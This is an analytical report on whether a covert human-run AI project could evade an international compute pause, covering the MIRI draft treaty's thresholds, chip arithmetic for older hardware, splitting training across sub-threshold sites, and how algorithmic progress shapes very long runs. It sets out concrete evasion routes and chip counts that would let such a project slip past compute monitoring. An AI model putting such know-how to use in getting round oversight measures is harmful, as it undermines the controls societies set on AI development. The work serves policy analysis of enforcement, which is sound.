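# Could a covert AI project use older chips, many small sites or very long training runs to evade a compute pause?

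## What a compute pause would forbid and what a covert effort would need

A compute pause is a binding national or international rule that forbids AI training above a stated amount of computation and requires monitoring of the chips that could do it. Its advocates want time to make advanced AI safe before anyone builds a system that people cannot control. They chose to limit computation because the most capable models have so far needed thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which very few companies can make. A covert project is an undeclared effort to train AI beyond what the pause allows, and opinions differ on how far one could get.

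A large group of chips fills a building and draws a lot of power, which inspectors can look for, and a pause can set a size threshold above which owners must declare their chips. But a group's size limits only how fast it computes, and total computation is speed multiplied by time. An evader could run a group below the threshold for years, use many such groups to work on the same model, or use a larger number of older chips. Each method could in theory reach any total, but success would depend on whether the evader could assemble the chips, sites or years required, and whether monitors would notice.

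### Chips, FLOP and the stages of training

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is a total, in FLOP. Chip speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, and 1 TFLOP/s is a trillion a second. AI chips differ from ordinary processors in doing a great many multiplications at once, and developers join them with fast links into clusters so that thousands can work on one model. The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia with a peak speed of about 990 TFLOP/s. One H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with that same peak speed, so ten chips a tenth as fast count as one. No real training run gets the full peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. The share that a run does achieve is its utilisation. So:

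total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × running time in seconds

A model is first pretrained to predict text or other data, which usually takes the most computation. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it according to how well it does. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A pause would usually permit inference, which complicates monitoring because the same chips can generally do all three.

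### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed draft of such a rule comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the articles of a treaty that the United States and China would lead, with a commentary on each. They describe the numbers as best guesses, open to revision. The limits apply to single training runs:

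| Size of the run | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned | Over 73 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over 2 years |

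For a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over all the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only methods on an approved list. Reinforcement learning would count like any other training.

The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, meaning any run after pretraining and any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of many of these, so no treaty can recall them, but one could still stop people from training them much further.

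The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities would appear, and because algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by an estimated factor of three each year. For the second reason, they would also ban research into better training methods. A covert project could therefore break the treaty without building anything dangerous. If it reached 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2025, its model would probably be no better than some that anyone can download.

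Limits on training runs do little unless someone can monitor the chips, so the draft sets a registration threshold, the size above which owners must declare a group of chips and accept monitoring. The threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 TFLOP/s of combined peak speed, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job over any network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Links inside AI clusters are much faster than 25 gigabits a second, while almost all internet connections outside data centres are slower.

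MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) includes a later amendment to the definition. Since April 2026, it has also covered any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The change is meant to make training across many small sites more expensive and easier to notice. Slower chips with a lot of memory can now fall under the rule well before their combined speed reaches 16 H100-equivalents.

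The threshold is no lower than 16 chips because hobbyists rarely own that many and smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect that the search may become quite difficult. A higher threshold would shorten the training time shown in the last column of the table. Scher and colleagues calculate that time assuming 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, and eight-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic behind the 990 TFLOP/s figure. On those assumptions, 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second and need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With 16-bit arithmetic they would need four years.

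Scher and colleagues judge a two-year run "somewhat impractical" for an evader. That seems fair for a hobbyist but less clearly so for a government. The post-training limit looks even weaker, because under the same assumptions an unregistered group of 16 chips could exceed it in 73 days. However, a run 100 times the training limit would take those 16 chips two centuries, and finishing it in two years would take 1,600 chips.

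The draft gives governments 120 days after it takes effect to find every group of chips above the threshold and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, while smaller groups might have to move. Each government would file a register of locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before any chips moved. Broken chips would count as working ones until they were destroyed under supervision. The draft also forbids governments from splitting up large groups of chips to avoid having them counted. Scher and colleagues list sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections on demand as ways to find chips. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

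Groups of chips below the threshold could stay outside these rules, though governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch for sales that add up to a larger group. Inspectors would continuously check what the chips in declared facilities were doing. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

### Other designs

The proposal by Scher and colleagues would hold AI roughly where it stands, potentially for decades. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a looser arrangement called Plan A. The plan is written as a scenario, which the group recommends but does not predict governments will follow. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and then scale up slowly together, so that superintelligence (AI far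 beyond human ability) does not arrive until 2040. The news site Semafor described the plan as a halt in frontier development for a couple of years, with plenty of economic growth from existing AI.

Under a fixed ceiling, a covert project's target stays the same, so being slow only adds to its risk of discovery. Under Plan A, lawful developers keep advancing and using more monitored computing, so a hidden project of constant size falls further behind them. But a world with more chips also has more that could go missing. A hidden project's shrinking share would only partly reassure Scher and colleagues, who think the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion.

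In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run approved models, while older chips gradually went out of service. They concede that nobody may be able to detect a single computer training a small model. But they think that going significantly beyond a frontier model such as OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, all disguised as something else the whole time. That is far more compute than 10²⁴ FLOP. Some of the disagreement over whether a pause is enforceable probably comes from people having different amounts of compute in mind.

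The Berkeley professors also want a thorough census of existing chips, because they doubt that countries would keep to the pause without one. They accept that cheating could get easier as training methods become more efficient.

### The legal position in December 2026

None of these designs is law. By early December 2026 no government was known to have put a binding compute pause in force, and the agreements between Washington and Beijing fell far short of one. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included that agreement. The same month,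 according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the American government tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Those restrictions are binding, but they govern who may buy or rent chips and do not cap training.

In the United States, six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in late September. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an analysis in Homeland Security News Wire by a former member of the government's foreign-investment review staff, found nothing in the accord that legally compels the signatories to change their behaviour. The White House announced firmer dates on 3 December. According to its statement, quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026)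 from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the companies will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These promises concern oversight and do not limit how much computation anyone can use.

The company pauses of 2026 were voluntary too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that announced the delay. Some American legislators want a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi in September to negotiate a treaty, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026), while Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist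 regulation", as VOA reported. Nobody has yet had a compute pause to evade, so the evidence on evasion has to come from calculations, experiments and related cases such as chip smuggling.

### Who might evade a pause, and by what route

A major state is the most capable evader. It has money, engineers and chips, and it controls the police and records that a search for hidden chips would rely on. Scher and colleagues name two threats that could bring down the agreement: secret state-backed projects in member countries, and countries that never join. A search for a state's hidden chips would depend on other states' intelligence services and their right to demand inspections.

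A company may already have the staff and hardware, but its government can demand its sales records, question its technicians and protect employees who report it. These powers are an obstacle only while the government wants the pause to work. If officials help the company, it becomes part of a state project.

A small group could perhaps find half a million dollars for hardware just under the threshold and never attract attention, but its training run would take two years. The group would also need skilled researchers, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research.

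Any evader could get the computation it needs in three ways. The first is to use undeclared chips, which the owner either kept out of the first count or obtained later through smuggling. The evader then has to keep a whole site secret, including its power supply, purchases and staff. The second is distributed training, in which one model trains on chips at separate sites joined by slow links. Each site would be a sub-threshold node, a group of connected chips small enough to fall below the registration threshold. Any one site looks lawful, but communication between sites is slow and the evader has many sites to equip and maintain. The third is to misuse declared chips, for instance by training in a data centre that reports only inference. This requires no hidden hardware, but inspectors already have access to the site.

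Older chips and very long runs are ways to extend any of these routes. An undeclared site can hold old chips as well as new ones, and a data centre that diverts a twentieth of its capacity needs twenty times as long as one that diverts all of it. A state could plausibly try every route at once. A company would most naturally misuse its own declared chips, and a small group has few options beyond a node or two below the threshold.

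## Calculations of how much compute older chips can supply

An old AI chip does the same kind of arithmetic as a new one, but more slowly and with more electricity per operation. Total FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, so a covert project could make up for slower chips with more chips, higher utilisation or a longer run.

One H100 running all year (about 31.5 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation does about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP. That is slightly more than the MIRI draft's threshold of 10²² FLOP, above which a developer would have to report a run.

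The number of chips includes only working chips. Some will fail during a run, which matters more in longer runs. Peak speed depends on how many bits a chip uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed on chips with circuits for the shorter format, but reduces precision. The 16-bit speed is the fairest basis for comparing generations, because older chips have no fast 8-bit format suited to training. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues counts either every operation in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using a shorter format does not reduce the count.

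Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" speed twice as high as the ordinary, "dense" one. A chip reaches the sparse speed only if a set share of the model's numbers are zeros that it can skip. Sparsity helps inference more readily than training, according to Nvidia's A100 data sheet (2021), so the dense speed is the right one here. Using the sparse speed in the formula would give half the number of chips that a run needs.

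### Why utilisation may fall with age

Utilisation is the hardest factor to estimate. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40 per cent in calculating how large a model an American government project could train. Scher and colleagues assumed 50 per cent. The calculations below use 40 per cent for every chip, which is probably too high for the older ones.

One reason is that older chips have less memory. A model with 100 billion parameters (the learned numbers), at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and training needs several times that for working data. Holding the parameters alone takes seven V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, even in the version with more memory, but only three H100s. Chips have to stop more often to exchange results when a model is split into more pieces.

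Nvidia's A100 data sheet compares how fast a recommendation model trained on two versions of the A100 with the same peak speed, one with 40 gigabytes of memory and one with 80. The 80-gigabyte version was three times as fast. The older V100 ran at 0.7 times the speed of the 40-gigabyte A100, whereas a formula based on peak speed would predict only 0.4. Memory therefore mattered more than peak speed in this test. The gap would probably be smaller for a language model, because recommendation models keep unusually large tables in memory and Nvidia was advertising the 80-gigabyte version.

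Older chips also have slower links to other chips in the same server, but they have less data to exchange. A V100's links carry up to 300 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for an H100, but the V100 computes only about an eighth as fast. It therefore has more than twice the link capacity relative to its computing speed. Traffic between servers is more likely to be a problem, since a project with V100s needs about eight times as many servers to do the same work.

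Training on V100s would also require software changes. In a 2021 comparison by Nvidia, the V100's matrix units (the circuits that do most of the calculations in training) support a single 16-bit format called FP16. The A100 added several other formats, including BF16, which covers a much wider range of values and, according to Nvidia, runs at the same speed. Developers now commonly train in BF16. On V100s they would have to use FP16 and rescale numbers so that the smallest were not rounded to zero. That takes extra engineering, but developers trained large models this way for years.

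It is hard to derive a single utilisation figure for old chips from this evidence. If V100s achieved 20 per cent of their peak throughput and H100s achieved 40 per cent, a project would need twice as many V100s as calculated below.

### Four generations compared

The table covers the SXM version of each chip, which Nvidia designs for servers with several linked chips, and gives dense 16-bit speeds.

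| Chip | Year introduced | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Maximum power (watts) | FLOP per joule at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 300 | 0.42 trillion |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 400 | 0.78 trillion |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 700 | 1.41 trillion |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 180 | 1,000 | 2.25 trillion |

The V100 figures come from Nvidia (2019) and the A100 figures from the data sheet already mentioned. For the H100, Nvidia lists only the sparse speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s. Lockwood's technical notes on the chip list both speeds and confirm that the dense speed is half the sparse one. Nvidia likewise gives a sparse speed for a board of eight B200s. Dividing that by eight and then halving it gives the dense speed per chip listed in Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU*.

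The last column divides peak speed by maximum power, which gives computation per joule because a watt is a joule per second. From the V100 to the B200, speed rose 18-fold but computation per joule rose only 5.4-fold, because each new chip also draws more power. Using older chips therefore raises the number of chips an evader needs by a larger factor than it raises electricity use.

### A frontier-scale run on old chips

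For a worked example, a useful target is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was the estimated training compute of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the largest estimate that the research group Epoch AI had published by September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). It is 500 times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. At 40 per cent utilisation, the two targets would take roughly these numbers of chips, with power for the chips alone:

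| Chip | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one year | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four years | 10²⁴ FLOP in one year | 10²⁴ FLOP in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 317,000 (95 MW) | 79,000 (24 MW) | 634 (190 kW) | 159 (48 kW) |
| A100 | 127,000 (51 MW) | 32,000 (13 MW) | 254 (102 kW) | 64 (25 kW) |
| H100 | 40,000 (28 MW) | 10,000 (7 MW) | 80 (56 kW) | 20 (14 kW) |
| B200 | 17,600 (18 MW) | 4,400 (4.4 MW) | 35 (35 kW) | 9 (9 kW) |

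Training for four years instead of one cuts the number of chips and the power needed to a quarter. The total energy stays the same, at about 246 gigawatt-hours for H100s and 833 for V100s, because each operation uses the same amount of energy.

Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's emissions at 154,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, using 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which implies about 314 gigawatt-hours of electricity. As a rough check, this is somewhat above the H100 figure here, as expected if Epoch included servers and cooling as well as chips.

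A data centre draws far more power than its chips alone. Berg and Ho put an eight-chip H100 server at 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip, and add a tenth for the building. On those figures, 40,000 H100s need about 56 MW, twice the 28 MW for the chips alone. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives the newer chip a total of roughly 1.7 kilowatts, compared with 1 kilowatt for the chip itself. If V100s also needed twice their chip power in total, the one-year run would need 190 MW. New York City uses 5,700 MW on average, by Berg and Ho's calculation, so training Grok 4 on these nine-year-old chips would take about a thirtieth of the city's supply.

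The V100s could also draw less power. Nvidia's V100 data sheet describes a setting that gives up to 80 per cent of the performance at half the power. A project that ran all its V100s this way would need about 400,000 of them, but they would draw 59 MW instead of 95 MW, not much more than the A100s would draw.

### Which assumptions matter most

The training limit that a covert project would have to exceed is by far the largest uncertainty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify limits on training. The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10²⁵, and proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre above 10²⁷. Exceeding these limits in a year would take about 80, 800 and 80,000 H100s respectively. This thousandfold range is far larger than any plausible error in utilisation.

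Even the compute used to train existing models is uncertain. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which it says are often vague. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so matching that model in a year might take anywhere from 900 to 8,000 H100s. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so models larger than Grok 4 may well exist by now. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 would raise the target to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and reaching it with a year-long training run would take 200,000 H100s or 1.6 million V100s.

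Better methods would reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues expect a threefold improvement each year if research continues, which would let a project match Grok 4 a year later with a third of the chips. They also warn that progress can come in jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A covert project that found a similar improvement would gain almost as much as it would by replacing every V100 with an H100.

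After the target, the number format probably has the most effect on how old and new chips compare. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and Nvidia puts its 8-bit speed at six times the A100's 16-bit speed. If a developer can train in 8-bit numbers throughout, it will need 20,000 H100s instead of the 40,000 in the table, but the same number of older chips. One H100 would then replace 16 V100s instead of eight. But peak speeds exaggerate the gain. Nvidia projects that H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, only up to four times as fast as A100s.

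The number of chips needed is inversely proportional to both utilisation and running time. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, as Scher and colleagues do, instead of Berg and Ho's 40 per cent reduces the number by a fifth. If utilisation on old hardware fell to 20 per cent, the project would need twice as many chips as at 40 per cent.

### What fits below the registration threshold

Under the MIRI draft, a group of chips is exempt from registration only if it stays within both the speed limit and the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s are exactly at both limits. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, they perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year and need five years to reach the draft's training limit. Scher and colleagues estimated two years, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation.

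The memory test makes a large difference to older chips:

| Chip | Most chips under the speed test | Most chips under the memory test | Yearly yield under both tests (FLOP) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 126 | 80 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8 years |
| V100, 32 GB | 126 | 40 | 0.6 × 10²³ | 16 years |
| A100, 40 GB | 50 | 32 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8 years |
| A100, 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 0.6 × 10²³ | 16 years |
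| H100 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5 years |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5 years |

If only the speed test applied, the age of the chips would hardly affect how much compute a node could supply. An evader could get about the same compute from 50 A100s or 126 V100s as from 16 H100s, though the older chips would use more electricity. The memory test limits older chips more because they have a lot of memory for their speed. An 80-gigabyte A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of the speed, so a node limited to 16 chips by memory supplies less than a third of the compute if it uses A100s. The B200 has almost the same ratio of speed to memory as the H100, so the memory test adds almost no further restriction on this newer chip.

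To reach Grok 4's total compute in one year, a project would need about 2,500 nodes of H100s, even if it lost nothing to slow communication between them. With 80-gigabyte A100s, it would need about 2,500 nodes under the speed test alone and 7,900 once the memory test is added. MIRI estimates that the memory test nearly doubles an evader's costs and multiplies the number of nodes by five. Based on chip counts alone, the test multiplies the number of nodes by only about three for the large A100 and V100, and doesn't change it for the H100. MIRI's estimate comes from a simulator of distributed training, so it presumably includes other hardware or other limits on how nodes work together.

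The other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would leave much larger clusters unregulated. Miotti's would regulate clusters from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and Aguirre's from 10¹⁸, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s if the limits refer to 16-bit speed. Matching Grok 4's training compute in a year would then take about 400 nodes under Miotti's proposal or 40 under Aguirre's, instead of 2,500 under MIRI's. A single node would still need about 800 or 80 years, respectively, to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP at which both proposals ban training. MIRI's lower threshold would therefore make a large project split itself among many more nodes, but its training limit is so low that one unregistered node can reach it within the working life of a research team.

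Gaming graphics cards can train models too, and the MIRI draft's definition of AI chips includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose. A high-end card often has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 53 of them would fit under the memory test. Gaming cards generally lack the fast direct links of data-centre chips, which makes them worse at training one large model together. Scher and colleagues worry that if methods improve threefold every year, the smallest group of chips that inspectors must watch will shrink at the same rate, though a few old gaming consoles do not concern them today. A threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three, when a few ordinary gaming computers could matter. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think doing so would be morally undesirable.

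### What age costs

It takes 3.2 A100s or 7.9 V100s to replace one H100 at equal utilisation. For the same work, the A100s use 1.8 times as much electricity as the H100, and the V100s use 3.4 times as much. Whether the work also costs more depends mostly on the price of the older chips.

The 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s comes to about $31,000 each, while Berg and Ho's figure of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar implies $45,000. At these prices, the 40,000 H100s needed to train Grok 4 in one year would cost between $1.3 billion and $1.8 billion. Electricity would add a relatively small amount, about $50 million for H100s or $170 million for V100s, assuming ten cents per kilowatt-hour and that servers and cooling double the power use. A project that bought V100s for less than about $3,600 each would therefore spend less on chips and electricity than one that bought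 H100s at $31,000 each.

That comparison leaves out the practical difficulties of using eight times as many chips. At eight chips to a server, the project would have to house, connect and repair about 40,000 servers instead of 5,000, and find engineers willing to make modern training code run on the older chips. It would also need to find 317,000 working V100s. It is unclear how many are still in service, and collecting a large share of them would probably mean dealing with many sellers.

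None of this limits the total compute a project can reach, because the age of the chips changes only how many it needs, or for how long. Even the larger run has a modest price for a government. Berg and Ho estimate that the Apollo programme at its peak took a share of the American economy worth $244 billion a year today, more than a hundred times the cost of those H100s. At that scale, it is harder to obtain the chips and keep the project secret than to pay for it. Neither is much of an obstacle at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a year-long run of that size takes only ten H100 servers or 80 V100 servers.

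## Calculations and hardware records on very long training runs

A covert project that cannot get enough chips could run the ones it has for years. But chips break during that time, and training methods improve, so a run that starts later may need far less compute to reach the same ability. How much the project gains from a longer run depends on how fast each of these happens.

### Why a later start can win

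Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer who must finish training by a fixed date and can choose when to start. Starting later leaves less time for training but gives access to cheaper chips and better methods. They concluded that large training runs would probably last less than 14 or 15 months, because longer runs would be outperformed by ones that started later.

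The argument is simplest for a project that has a fixed stock of chips and settles its training method on the first day. Suppose that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of g each year. If a run starts S years from now and lasts L years, its output at today's efficiency is:

effective FLOP = yearly FLOP of the chips × g^S × L

If the finishing date is fixed, a longer run has to start earlier, with an older training method. Slightly lengthening a run of L years adds compute at a proportional rate of 1/L a year. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, using the older one reduces the run's effective compute at a rate of ln(g) a year. The best length is L = 1/ln(g), where the gain and the loss balance, and it doesn't depend on the number of chips.

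The same length is best for a project with no deadline that wants to reach a certain ability as soon as possible. If the job would take longer than 1/ln(g) years with today's methods, the project should wait until it would take exactly that long, and then start. Sixteen H100s, the most that can stay unregistered under the MIRI draft, need about five years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To get a model as good as 10²⁴ FLOP would buy with today's methods, their owner would do best as follows:

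| Yearly improvement (g) | Best run length | Wait before starting | Total time | FLOP used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.5 years, so start at once | None | 5 years | 10²⁴ |
| 1.5 | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 4.9 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 11 months | 1.6 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 × 10²³ |

At g = 3, waiting halves the total time, and the run uses less than a fifth of the compute at the draft's threshold for banning training. The benefit of waiting is much larger over longer periods. If the deadline is five years away, an 11-month run at the end achieves about 16 times as much as a five-year run that starts now.

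Sevilla and colleagues assumed that methods improve more slowly, and they also counted falling chip prices and rising budgets. With falling chip prices alone, they calculated that the best length for a training run was 3.6 years. Adding better methods, at a rate taken from image recognition, cut this to 1.2 years, and adding rising budgets cut it to 6.5 months. Epoch AI later updated the estimate for chips and methods together to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, assuming that methods improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. It also found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around 2027.

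Past developers do not seem to have reasoned this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared the model with 95 training runs. The longest lasted six months, which fits most of the predicted limits. But developers used chips that were on average 2.5 years out of date, and they could usually have got more compute per dollar by training for longer. In a reply, a member of Epoch's staff still defended a limit of about a year, as long as hardware and methods keep improving at recent rates. The model is therefore more useful for estimating the maximum length of a run than for explaining how companies make decisions, and a pause would change the conditions that maximum depends on.

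### What a pause changes

A commercial developer that waits gets better chips, a bigger budget and better methods. A covert project would have trouble buying chips at any date, so it would gain little from waiting besides better methods. If the pause also slowed research, even that benefit would shrink. With no progress at all, starting a run later would have no advantage, and only breakdowns, discovery and the owner's patience would limit the run's length.

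The MIRI draft's ban on research into training methods would therefore make very long runs more attractive relative to waiting. It would also slow a covert project overall. In the table, total time rises from 2.5 years to five as g falls from 3 to 1.1. Plan A would have the opposite effect on both, because developers would publish their research. A hidden project could then use new methods without having to develop them, and would gain more from a short, late run than from years of training.

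### Taking in new methods midway

The calculation assumes that a run keeps the method it started with. Readers commenting on *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save a model's state during training and can resume on new chips or with a better method. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which a developer with a growing budget keeps adding newer chips but cannot change the method. The best run length in that case was 10.2 months.

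OpenAI tried something closer to what the objectors had in mind. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 over ten months. More than twenty times, the team changed the model, its training or the version of the game and transferred what the model had learned so that training could continue, a process they called "surgery". OpenAI Five went on to beat the world champions. The team then trained a second model from scratch with only the final set-up, which took two months and about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the original 6.7 × 10²². The second model won over 98 per cent of its games against the finished OpenAI Five.

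Surgery clearly saved time during development. Berner and colleagues estimated that restarting after every major change would have taken 40 months, though they acknowledged the estimate was naive. But the original model used five times as much compute as the one trained from scratch and ended up weaker. That factor of five probably exaggerates the penalty for a language model, because much of the original run went on experiments and on changes to the game. The team also could not have started with the final set-up, which relied on what they had learned over ten months.

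One commenter on *The longest training run* argued that the penalty depends on the kind of improvement. A half-trained model can learn from better data, but adopting a new architecture or number format may require restarting training. A covert project that kept the same chips would at least avoid the problems of moving a model to different hardware.

Even a run that adopted every improvement instantly and with no overhead would gain less effective compute from its early years than from its later ones, because its methods would improve over time. At g = 3, the first four years of a five-year run would supply only a third of the total. At g = 1.5, they would supply almost two thirds, so the benefit of a very long run depends heavily on how fast methods improve.

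### Competing estimates of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of the common estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. It found that this compute halves about every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The estimate covers only pretraining and uses models from 2012 to 2023.

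Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a factor of six. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way, so the differences between them showed how much extra compute improved ability. The researchers credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimate depends heavily on the family used. LLaMA 2 gives a factor of four and LLaMA 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from one (no progress) to 50.

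The highest estimate is for catching up to capabilities that earlier models had already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how fast the minimum training compute used to reach a given score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. It fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels of ability, and by a weighted average factor of 60. Both figures include post-training. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from two to 200.

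A covert project might well aim to catch up with existing models, but the measured rate of catching up may include help from other developers' compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation, and that estimates usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with 3 per cent of that model's training compute. Distillation can help a latecomer match an existing model much more easily than surpass it, so a project that wanted to surpass every available model should expect slower progress.

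*The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives its author's personal best guess, including post-training, as a factor of ten a year, with an 80 per cent interval of two to 50. It describes the evidence as poor because developers rarely disclose their training compute and some tune their models to do well on the benchmarks. The best run length is five months if the factor is ten and three months if it is 60. For a project that can use the improvements as they appear, a multi-year run is a bad plan anywhere in the range of these central estimates.

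### Whether the gains would reach a project with little compute

A covert project might not get improvements at anything like those rates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together the innovations saved less than a factor of ten. The researchers estimated that other innovations, which they could not test, saved less than another factor of ten. The combined saving for small models is therefore under a factor of 100, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for progress between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 100 over 11 years is only about 1.5 a year, and the best run length at that rate is nearly two and a half years.

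Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer's compute savings over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew as models got bigger. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from developers using more compute with a few existing ones.

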